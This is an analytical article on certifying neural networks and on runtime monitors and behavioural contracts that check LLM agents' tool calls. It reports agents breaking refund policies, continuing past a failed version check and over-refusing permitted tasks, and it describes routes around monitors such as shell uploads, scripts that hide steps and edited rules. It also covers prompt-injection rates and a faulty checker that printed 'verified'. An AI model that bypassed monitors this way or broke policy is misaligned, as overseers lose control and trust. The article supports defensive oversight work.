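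The extra requirement often reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, and it cannot help a network already trained without it. Some inputs will also remain uncertified, because any useful classifier has boundaries between classes where a tiny change in the input alters the answer. Tobler and colleagues therefore certify individual outputs. They compute L once, after which each output needs only a few comparisons, so the software could log the result beside every decision.

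### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without examining the network's internal structure. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the input changes slightly, the noisy copies still come from largely the same range of inputs, so the vote cannot change much.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer with a probability of at least p, where p is more than ½. Then no change shorter than

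R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

The true probability p is unknown, so the software must estimate it. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image as a 7. If p were 0.993 or less, this would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. So p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23.

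The certificate is statistical, but unlike a test, it covers every image within the distance R, including those that nobody sampled. The uncertainty comes only from the estimate of p. About ten of 10,000 such certificates could be false, whereas a sound verifier with correct inputs would issue no false ones. A dishonest provider could also repeat the sampling until it got a lucky result, so an auditor should draw the noise independently.

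The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original network. A company that certifies the vote but then runs the network once per image to save money has no certificate for what it deployed.

### What an auditor could do with a certificate

An auditor can easily check a counterexample by running the network on the input and looking at the output. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues require any verifier that reports a violation to supply an input that reproduces it.

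Proving that no counterexample exists takes more evidence. For the first hand example, the certificate could consist of the two upper lines, with r₁ and r₂ for the outputs of the ReLUs:

r₁ − x/2 ≤ ½

r₂ + x/2 ≤ ½

and the instruction to multiply each by 1 and add them. The auditor checks that the lines are valid for inputs between −1 and 1, that neither multiplier is negative, that the left sides add up to r₁ + r₂, and that the right sides add up to no more than 1.5. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same three checks on the multipliers for larger problems. When the verifier has split the problem, the certificate becomes a tree, and the auditor also has to confirm that the cases cover all of C and that each has its own proof.

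The auditor does not need to know how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore treats the solver as untrusted and checks its certificates in exact arithmetic. *BlockCert* (2025) describes an older precedent, proof-carrying code, in which a computer receives a program with a proof that it is safe and checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may take the developer days, but a regulator, insurer or customer could check it with a much simpler program.

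Certificates can be very large, because a proof has to account for every case in the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from these proofs. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

The program that certifies a model also has to be checked. Tobler and colleagues found a bug in Leino and colleagues' certifier that a model's publisher could exploit. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then calculated a value for L that was far too small. It reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but Tobler and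 colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified. They then wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny.

Formal proofs can miss faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for other solvers. In one test, a checker with a deliberate fault passed formal verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The project does not accept an agent's evidence about its own work, and a separate agent rebuilds and retests everything from a clean state.

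Anyone who checks a certificate needs the network's weights, the exact specification and a trustworthy checker. This is practical for ACAS Xu, whose networks fit in 3 MB. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to give an auditor access or run the checker in trusted hardware. Either way, the certificate should include a hash of the weights to tie it to the deployed network.

The certificate can also help assign responsibility after an accident. Suppose an aircraft's log shows "clear of conflict" while another aircraft was directly ahead, and the logged input lies within C, the set of inputs for which the developer had proved that the network could not give this output. If the certificate and the log are correct, the verified network cannot have produced the output, so investigators should look for a different network on board or a fault in the software that runs it. If a faulty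 sensor reported the wrong distance, the network may have behaved exactly as proved, because the proof applies to the numbers the network receives, whether or not they are accurate. If the logged input lies outside C, the proof does not cover it, so the certificate can't be used to defend the developer or to show a fault.

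## The case for behavioural contracts enforced while an agent runs

Reluplex timed out on some properties of networks with only 300 ReLUs, and a language model has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text as input. An agent's actions are much easier to check than its reasoning. In the email case, the model may read, plan and redraft unpredictably, but nothing leaves the firm until the model requests a call to the mail tool. The request has a few fields, such as a recipient and an attachment, which a short program can check against a rule before the email goes out.

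Written instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's refund policy, which allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal, and the model tried to issue it.

A check on tool calls also works the same way whichever model makes them. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedures forbade. With the procedures in its prompt, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 94% of the forbidden tasks correctly, but one based on the smaller Flash-Lite handled only 45% correctly. With an external check on tool calls, both reached 98%.

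### From design by contract to agents

Design by contract, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* credits to Bertrand Meyer, attaches three kinds of condition to software. A precondition must hold before a routine runs, a postcondition must hold when it finishes, and an invariant must hold before and after every operation. For a routine that withdraws money from an account, the precondition might be that the balance covers the amount, the postcondition that the balance has fallen by exactly that amount, and the invariant that the balance is never negative. These conditions help assign responsibility, because a failed precondition points to a fault in the caller and a failed postcondition points to one in the routine.

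*Agentic Behavior Engineering* replaces the contract's postcondition with a class of acceptable outcomes. Preconditions become the authority and evidence the agent needs before it acts, and invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. The contract also has to distinguish a failed lookup from a negative answer. If the authorisation server times out, the agent must not conclude either that a grant exists or that none does. It must name the missing evidence and either hold back or refer the decision to a person. The paper illustrates the method with worked examples but has no controlled experiment.

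Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, adds a way to write rules about the order of events. The rules are written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program can translate a temporal formula into a monitor, which reads events one at a time and stores only what it needs to check the rule. Because the monitor checks only the current run, not every possible run, it avoids the exponential growth that makes neural networks hard to verify.

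Xiao and colleagues combine such monitors with assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers developed for systems such as vehicles. A contract pairs an assumption A about the environment with a guarantee G by the component. The component satisfies the contract if

behaviours of the component ⊆ G ∪ not-A

so it has to keep the guarantee only where the assumption holds. In the email case, the assumption might be that the authorisation server answers every query, and the guarantee that the agent sends only approved attachments. If the server fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption instead of a breach by the agent. It can do this only for failures that it can observe, and a false approval that looks valid would pass as a true one.

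### Why every action must pass the monitor

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a reference monitor, a long-established idea in computer security. A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every security-relevant event and stops those that violate the policy. It must be impossible to bypass.

The mail gateway is a good place for a monitor because every external email passes through it. A monitor in the harness can check only the tool calls that the harness handles. If the agent can also run shell commands, it could upload summary.pdf to a website without calling the mail tool, and a monitor that checks only emails would not detect the upload.

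In one of the violations VIGIL missed, an agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between these two steps. Both happened inside the script, so the monitor detected only a single command and could not check the steps against the rule.

A firm that relies on a monitor therefore has to close the routes that bypass it. It could block the agent's direct network access and keep the mail password where only the gateway can read it. The firm must also stop the agent from editing the rules or the monitor's memory.

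### What a monitor can enforce

Xiao et al. and Li et al. both build on the work of Fred Schneider, who showed in 2000 that a monitor which watches a run and halts it can enforce only safety properties. Here, a safety property is one whose violation can always be seen at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. An example is "No unapproved attachment leaves the firm." The requirement that "the client eventually receives a reply" does not qualify, because a reply could still come however long the client has waited.

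The monitor can give a rule one of four verdicts during an unfinished run: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far or unsatisfied so far. Suppose a shop's agent must send a confirmation after each refund. Right after a refund, the rule is unsatisfied so far, but the agent can still satisfy it, so the monitor has no reason to block the next action. At the end of the session, Xiao and colleagues' system reminds the agent of any outstanding duty and records a failure if the agent still does not perform it.

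If an agent has a duty to send a confirmation, a deadline makes that duty enforceable. When the confirmation must be the agent's next action, a monitor can reject every other action until the agent sends it. However, the monitor cannot make the agent act, so the agent may stop without sending the confirmation.

Timing also limits enforcement. The monitor can check a call's arguments before the tool runs, but it can check the result only afterwards. If the result breaks a rule, the monitor can withhold it from the model but cannot undo what the tool has done.

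### The email rule on a five-step trace

The core of policy P-7 is a rule about order. For every file f and outside address r,

□( send(f, r) ⇒ ◇⁻ approve(f, r) )

where □ means "always" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". The event send(f, r) is a request by the agent to email the file with hash f to r. The event approve(f, r) is a report from the authorisation server that a signed-in person has approved a grant for that file and recipient. The monitor needs to remember only the approved pairs.

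In this invented variation on the email case, the agent edits the summary after the manager has approved it.

| Step | Event | Approved pairs | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent writes summary.pdf, hash 6d1f | None | Allows |
| 2 | Agent requests an email of 6d1f to lee@client.example | None | Blocks: no approval |
| 3 | R. Osei approves 6d1f for lee@client.example | (6d1f, lee) | Records the pair |
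| 4 | Agent edits summary.pdf, hash now a204 | (6d1f, lee) | Allows |
| 5 | Agent requests an email of a204 to lee@client.example | (6d1f, lee) | Blocks: approval covers another file |

The monitor has to act before the mail tool runs, because an approval that arrives after the email is sent cannot satisfy the rule. At step 2, the monitor can send the model the name of the missing approval so the agent can request it. At step 5, a rule that checked only for an earlier approval would have allowed the agent to send text that the manager never saw.

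Separate rules for the file and the recipient would also fail. If the manager had approved a204 for a colleague and another file for Lee, both rules would be met even though nobody had approved a204 for Lee.

Xiao and colleagues' monitor removes blocked requests from the trace it uses for later checks, since they never took effect. The harness should still log them for the auditor.

### AgentSpec: triggers and responses

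*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action instead, or have the language model reconsider. The software plugs into the agent framework LangChain and applies the rules before an action, after its result and at the end of the task.

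The researchers wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and gave a coding agent 750 instructions to produce such code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs that were not flagged, 58 did not contain the flaw the agent had been told to introduce. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary. Because the agent received only risky instructions, the test does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

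They also tested an agent that controls a robot in a simulated home, giving it instructions such as to pour water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

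### Agent-C and VIGIL: temporal rules checked by a solver

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, and Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
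3. An SMT solver, the kind of program that can also verify small neural networks, looks for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule.
4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the start of the faulty call and generate from there. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with a closed model Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

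Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. They tested the system on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 in which the customer wanted something forbidden. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Utility counts only tasks completed without breaking the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents had previously completed by breaking the rules. It therefore doesn't show that they completed more tasks overall.

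The theorem covers the formal rules, which may differ from the policy they came from. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the facts it has looked up. In the email case, a manager could revoke a grant after the check but before the email is delivered.

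VIGIL can convert a whole run, including commands and scripts, into a list of events with named arguments. A language model drafts formal rules from the written instructions that come with an agent's tools, and a solver checks the events against those rules. When the solver finds a contradiction, it identifies the event responsible for an investigator to examine.

Li and colleagues evaluated VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It caught 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged eight of the 80 harmless runs. On the same runs, AgentSpec caught 34 and wrongly flagged 12, and a language model that judged whole runs caught 48 and wrongly flagged five. VIGIL's advantage was greatest on this set, where many violations depended on several steps. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually revealed the violation, VIGIL barely outperformed AgentSpec.

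A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious burden where violations are rare. If one run in 100 broke a rule, then among 1,000 runs VIGIL would catch nine or ten violations and flag about 99 harmless runs. One false alarm occurred because the language model left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so the rule flagged a change to a single appointment. The test used recorded runs, so it could not measure how many tasks an agent would have completed after being blocked.

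Li and colleagues then ran 216 tasks with tool packages from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if a Databricks program was out of date. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent continued. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. The language model's drafting took 4.05 seconds of that and the solver took 0.27. A firm could avoid most of the delay by reusing its rules.

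### ContrAgent: one contract for blocking and auditing

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses the same contracts to block actions during a run and to grade recorded runs afterwards. Its rules combine temporal operators with simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Every rule is absolute, whereas Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts allows some violations.

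The main test covered 280 tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled correctly | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model made the agents refuse many tasks that the procedures allowed. Longer procedures made this worse. When a procedure had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. ContrAgent's largest drop was in healthcare, where success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent gave up after being blocked when it could have tried again.

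The same contracts did less well on recordings from 23 models. They wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for any model. But they caught only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts rather than errors in the checks. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

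ContrAgent also blocked many prompt injections in recorded runs. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A classifier that looked for injected text lowered the attack success rate further, to 7.95%, but reduced task completion to 41.9%. The benchmark supplied ContrAgent with the recipients and other targets each task legitimately needed, an advantage a firm would rarely have.

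Grading runs against the contracts revealed breaches that ordinary benchmark scores had missed. In 97% to 99% of the customer-service runs counted as successes for Claude 3.7, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbade. A monitor enforcing this rule would have intervened in almost all of these runs, over what may be a minor formality. A firm could find such cases by checking old runs against its rules before it starts enforcing them.

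### ProbGuard: predicting a breach

The monitors described so far intervene only when a proposed action would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor meant to intervene earlier. It uses a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, learned from an agent's behaviour.

Suppose a household robot has just filled a mug. In earlier runs, it then went to the laptop 30% of the time, and half of those times it poured the water on the laptop. The predicted risk is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the monitor would intervene while the robot was still holding the mug and could easily be sent elsewhere.

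However, some interventions are unnecessary. If the estimate in the example is right, 85% of the runs that the monitor interrupts at this point would have ended harmlessly. The prediction may also become unreliable when the firm changes the model or its instructions. *ProbGuard* reports that the method improved safety while preserving task performance in household-robot and self-driving tests. An auditor would still have to treat a predicted breach differently from an actual one, because the agent had not yet broken a rule.

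### Agent Contracts: budgets that survive delegation

*Agent Contracts*, which limits the time and resources that agents use, describes a company whose two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A limit on each agent separately would not prevent this kind of loss if agents could create helpers with new budgets. The framework therefore requires that

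b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where B is the parent agent's budget and each b is the share given to one helper. Any budget that a helper doesn't use returns to a common pool.

In one experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. A contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds; without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, but the agents solved 37 problems (52.9%) instead of 42 (60.0%). The difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), though a test of 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of this size.

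The monitor can enforce a token budget only between calls, because it gets a call's token count only after the call ends. In a second experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The paper still reports no violations of the budget rule in 50 trials, because the rule covers how agents divide the budget, and an agent can exceed a correctly allocated share without violating it.

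### AgentBound: signed decisions

A monitor's decision can also become evidence. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that checks three sources before each action. The authorisation states what the agent may access, a "constitution" signed by the agent's owner gives the owner's rules, and a contract from the target site describes what the action does and whether it is reversible. Each source yields a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest. If the authorisation permitted an email but the constitution required a review, the email would wait for a person to review it. That person could not override a denial from the authorisation.

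AgentBound then produces a receipt that records the action, the three verdicts, the final decision, and the version and hash of the owner's rules. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can later retrieve the same rules and recompute the decision.

For agents that run on a schedule, AgentBound issues a new short-lived permission for each run, tied to the latest version of the owner's rules, so the owner can change the rules without authorising the agent again.

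Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results. They assume that no action can bypass the system and that its signing keys stay secret. An auditor who recomputes a decision also relies on the receipt's description of the action. If that description wrongly labelled the recipient as internal, the auditor would reach the same mistaken permit.

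## Contracts that tolerate some violations, and how they fared in tests

A monitor that blocks every breach suits a rule such as P-7, because nobody can recall an attachment once it has left the firm. It is less suitable for a rule that emails must be polite, since a firm may not want to stop its agent over one curt sentence. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes contracts that forbid some violations outright and accept others if the agent soon corrects them. Bhardwaj argues that demanding perfect compliance at every step is impractical because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run.

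### The parts of a contract

Bhardwaj writes a contract as

C = (P, Iₕ, Iₛ, Gₕ, Gₛ, R)

- P contains the preconditions for starting the session.
- Iₕ and Iₛ are hard and soft invariants, which are conditions on the state of the run. A hard invariant might be that no output contains personal data, and a soft one that the tone is professional.
- Gₕ and Gₛ are hard and soft governance constraints, which limit the agent's actions. A spending cap would be hard, and a warning about token use would be soft.
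- R is the recovery mechanism. It assigns corrective steps to a broken soft constraint, such as asking the model to rewrite its reply. If R has no remedy, the monitor refers the problem to a person.

P-7 would belong in Gₕ. The monitor reads named fields, such as a tone score, and compares them with the rules in under 10 milliseconds per action. Another program has to produce the tone score first, which Bhardwaj lists as a limitation.

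### What (p, δ, k)-satisfaction means

Let Cₕ(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and Cₛ(t) the share of soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session if, once the preconditions hold,

P[ Cₕ(t) = 1 at every step t ] ≥ p

P[ whenever Cₛ(t) < 1 − δ, Cₛ(t′) ≥ 1 − δ at some step t′ from t to t + k ] ≥ p

With probability at least p, the agent must break no hard constraint during the session. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of broken soft constraints exceeds δ, the agent must bring it back to δ or less within k steps. Bhardwaj suggests p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3 for a financial adviser. The k-step limit sets a deadline for recovery, whereas Xiao and colleagues' system leaves some duties open until the end of the session.

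The soft condition allows frequent violations. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.10, the agent could break the same one at every step without ever having to correct it. With k = 3, it could fall below the threshold on three of every four steps, as long as it complied on the fourth. A firm that cares how often violations happen would need a separate limit on their number.

### What recovery adds over 100 steps

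Suppose an agent complies with probability q = 0.99 at each step of a 100-step session. If the steps are independent, the probability of a session without violations is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

Now suppose that recovery corrects a violation with probability r = 0.95. A given step then produces an uncorrected violation with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Adding this up over 100 steps gives at most 0.05, so the probability that the agent corrects every violation is at least

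1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

Bhardwaj describes this as turning a 36.6% compliance probability into a 95% guarantee. But the 36.6% is the probability of no violation, while the 95% includes corrected violations as compliance. With or without recovery, 63.4% of sessions would contain at least one violation. Recovery doesn't help with hard constraints, because a single violation breaches the contract. To reach p = 0.99 over 100 steps, an agent would need about a 0.9999 probability of meeting its hard constraints at each step.

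The figure of 0.366 depends on Bhardwaj's assumption that steps are independent. If all the violations fell in one session out of 100, in which the agent broke the rule at every step, 99% of sessions would be clean. The 0.95 bound adds probabilities, so it holds even if steps are not independent, provided that recovery corrects 95% of violations, including those in sessions where the agent keeps failing.

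Bhardwaj also says that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If the steps are independent, the true probability is 0.9995 raised to the number of steps, which still decays exponentially, though about 20 times more slowly. After 2,000 steps it is 0.37, while the linear bound is 0.

### Sessions with and without a contract

Bhardwaj first tested the monitoring software on AgentContract-Bench, a set of 200 invented runs in areas such as customer support and healthcare. The software found every violation, but each run already had fields recording facts such as whether a reply included personal data, so the software only had to compare those fields with the rules. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the test checks the software's consistency rather than its ability to find violations in an agent's own text.

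The live experiments covered 1,980 sessions, all using one financial-advice contract or a reduced version of it. The main experiment ran each of seven models through 60 six-turn sessions on ten tasks, such as retirement planning. In half of the sessions, the model's instructions listed the contract's rules, and a monitor prompted the model to rewrite any reply that broke a soft constraint. The other half had neither the rules nor the monitor. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged every reply against 12 constraints.

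| Model | Hard compliance with contract | Hard compliance without | Soft violations per session with contract | Soft violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 6.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.989 | 0.986 | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 6.83 | 0.20 |
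| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.57 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.973 | 0.961 | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The difference in hard compliance was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. The software logged hard violations but did not block or correct them, so any real gain probably came from the rules in the instructions.

All the scores depend on the judge. Bhardwaj planned to compare it with a human expert on 100 sessions, or 7,200 separate judgments, and set a target of at least 0.75 for Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Bhardwaj promises the results in the paper's discussion section, but they are not there.

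During the experiments, the content filter on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, reacted to contract terms such as "prohibited" and blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj switched to a less strict filter and softened the contract's wording.

### Why soft violations rose

Agents with contracts showed about 60 times as many soft violations as agents without them. Bhardwaj calls this the transparency effect, on the view that the contract reveals violations that would have happened anyway, just as a new test suite reveals bugs a program already had.

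This explanation conflicts with the experiment's design. Bhardwaj reports replaying the sessions that had run without contracts through the same evaluator, with the same constraints. If those sessions had contained hidden violations, the evaluator should have detected them, but it detected almost none. Either the contracts made the agents' soft behaviour worse, or the evaluator did not evaluate the two groups in the same way.

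The published numbers point towards a difference in scoring, although the contracts could have changed the agents' behaviour, because only one group had the rules in its instructions and received requests to rewrite. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93 hard violations per session with a contract and 2.07 without one. Its hard compliance was 0.946 with a contract and 0.914 without, which implies about 36 and 24 checks per session, respectively. If the evaluator had made 36 checks per session in both groups, compliance without a contract would have been about 0.943, and the significant difference would have almost disappeared.

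GPT-5.2's soft violations are also suspiciously regular. The mean of 6.07 per session and the reported effect size of 33.82 exactly fit 28 sessions with six violations, two with seven, and none in any session without a contract. Each session had six turns, so a single constraint that failed on every turn would produce this pattern. A software fault could also produce it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, by Bhardwaj and two co-authors, describes such a fault in an earlier version of the software. Two parts of the program stored the same field in different formats, so a constraint could pass during enforcement and fail during measurement. The paper does not connect the fault to the original experiments, but it does caution against the large effect sizes. It explains that the group without contracts detected almost no soft violations "by construction", because it had no means of reporting them.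 This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original account, in which one evaluator was used for both groups. The soft-violation counts are therefore poor evidence that contracts either reveal violations or cause them.

### Recovery and attacks

In 12-turn sessions with four models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from all their soft violations, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 50% and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. At a recovery rate of 17%, the bound in the 100-step example would be 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.17, which is below the 0.366 chance of having no violation. Despite recovering from all its soft violations, GPT-5.2 still averaged 15.70 violations per session. Outside the experiments, the software by default only reports a soft violation, and the firm has to supply the correction.

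Bhardwaj also ran 600 sessions with parts of the contract removed. Disabling recovery lowered an overall reliability index by about 0.21, but the index includes recovery success, so it falls when recovery is off even if the agent behaves identically. The number of soft violations was 6.07 for GPT-5.2 and 6.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, both with and without recovery. Separate random sessions would seldom agree so exactly. Each session also used only about a fifth as many tokens as in the main experiment, although the number of turns was the same. Reusing one set of sessions for all five versions of the contract would explain both facts, but Bhardwaj states that each version had its own sessions.

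A further 720 sessions included an attack or a misleading request at the third turn. Hard compliance stayed at or above 0.911 afterwards for agents with contracts. The largest fall was 0.067, when Llama 3.3 70B received conflicting instructions. The published results omit hard compliance for agents without contracts, so they don't show whether the contracts helped.

### Behavioural drift

A long session may change an agent's behaviour gradually, without any single serious violation. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score:

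D(t) = w₁ × (weighted share of constraints broken) + w₂ × (change in the mix of actions)

The second term measures how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a reference session where it complied. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. The default weights are 0.6 for the first term and 0.4 for the second. If an agent breaks one of 12 equally weighted constraints and the divergence is 0.1, its drift score is 0.6 × 1/12 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.09.

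The second term could give early warning of a problem, but it can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a financial adviser's agent looking up tax rules more often before a filing deadline. Bhardwaj accepts that an outdated reference could cause false alarms.

To predict drift, Bhardwaj assumes that it follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is a constant upward push, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction grows with D, so the push and correction balance at D = α/γ, the long-run average. This is a standard result for the equation, which describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10, average drift settles at 0.2.

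Bhardwaj emphasises that if γ is greater than α, average drift stays below 1. This bound is almost useless to a firm, because the drift score cannot exceed 1 by definition. An agent that broke nine-tenths of its constraints could still score below 1. A specific value of α/γ, such as 0.2, would be useful, but only if agents follow the equation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* acknowledges that the equation allows scores below 0 and above 1.

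The 12-turn sessions gave weak support for the equation, which predicts that drift rises fastest at first and then levels off. For GPT-5.2, drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other models showed a similar late rise. Bhardwaj interprets the results as bounded drift because no model's average exceeded 0.264, but drift was still rising when the sessions ended, so we can't tell from them where it would stop.

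The fitted curves do not support the abstract's statement that the contracts kept long-run drift below 0.27. The fitted long-run level is 0.500 for both GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, 0.349 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.259 for Mistral Large 3. For GPT-5.2, the fitted γ was 0.02 per turn. At that rate, drift would take about 35 turns to get halfway to its long-run level, and the 12-turn sessions were too short to test that prediction.

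The sessions also do not show that contracts reduce drift. Bhardwaj recorded no drift for agents without a contract, on the grounds that they had no specification to drift from. But the evaluator had scored those agents against the contract's constraints, and the first term of drift, calculated from those scores, would probably have been lower for them than for the agents with contracts.

### Combining contracts across agents

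Firms often divide work among several agents. Bhardwaj uses the example of a loan application that passes from an intake agent to an analysis agent and then to a decision agent. Two agents' contracts combine safely if four conditions hold:

1. The first agent's output has the form that the second expects.
2. The first agent's results, together with the checks at the handover, guarantee the second agent's preconditions. This fails if the analysis agent needs a credit score that the intake agent never obtained.
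3. The second agent's rules do not forbid any action that the first agent's rules allow.
4. The first agent's recovery steps leave the second agent's preconditions intact.

The third condition is too strict for many firms. A firm that sensibly lets only its intake agent read bank records does not meet it.

The four conditions suffice if each agent always keeps its contract. For agents that keep it only with some probability, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition. Once the handover succeeds, the second agent's chance of success must not depend on whether the first agent kept its own contract. The probability that the whole chain complies is then at least

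p₁ × p₂ × pₕ

where pₕ is the probability of a successful handover. For five agents that each comply with probability 0.95, and four handovers that each succeed with probability 0.98, the result is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested the assumption that agents fail independently on 18,000 retail and finance tasks, each of which passed through two agents. Ordinary code scored the results, and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents used the same model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks on which at least one failed, both failed on 90%.

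A failure by the first agent can spoil the second agent's input, which would explain some of the overlap. However, agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. Replacing the second agent's model with a different one reduced the overlap from 90% to 74% or 79%, depending on the model. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

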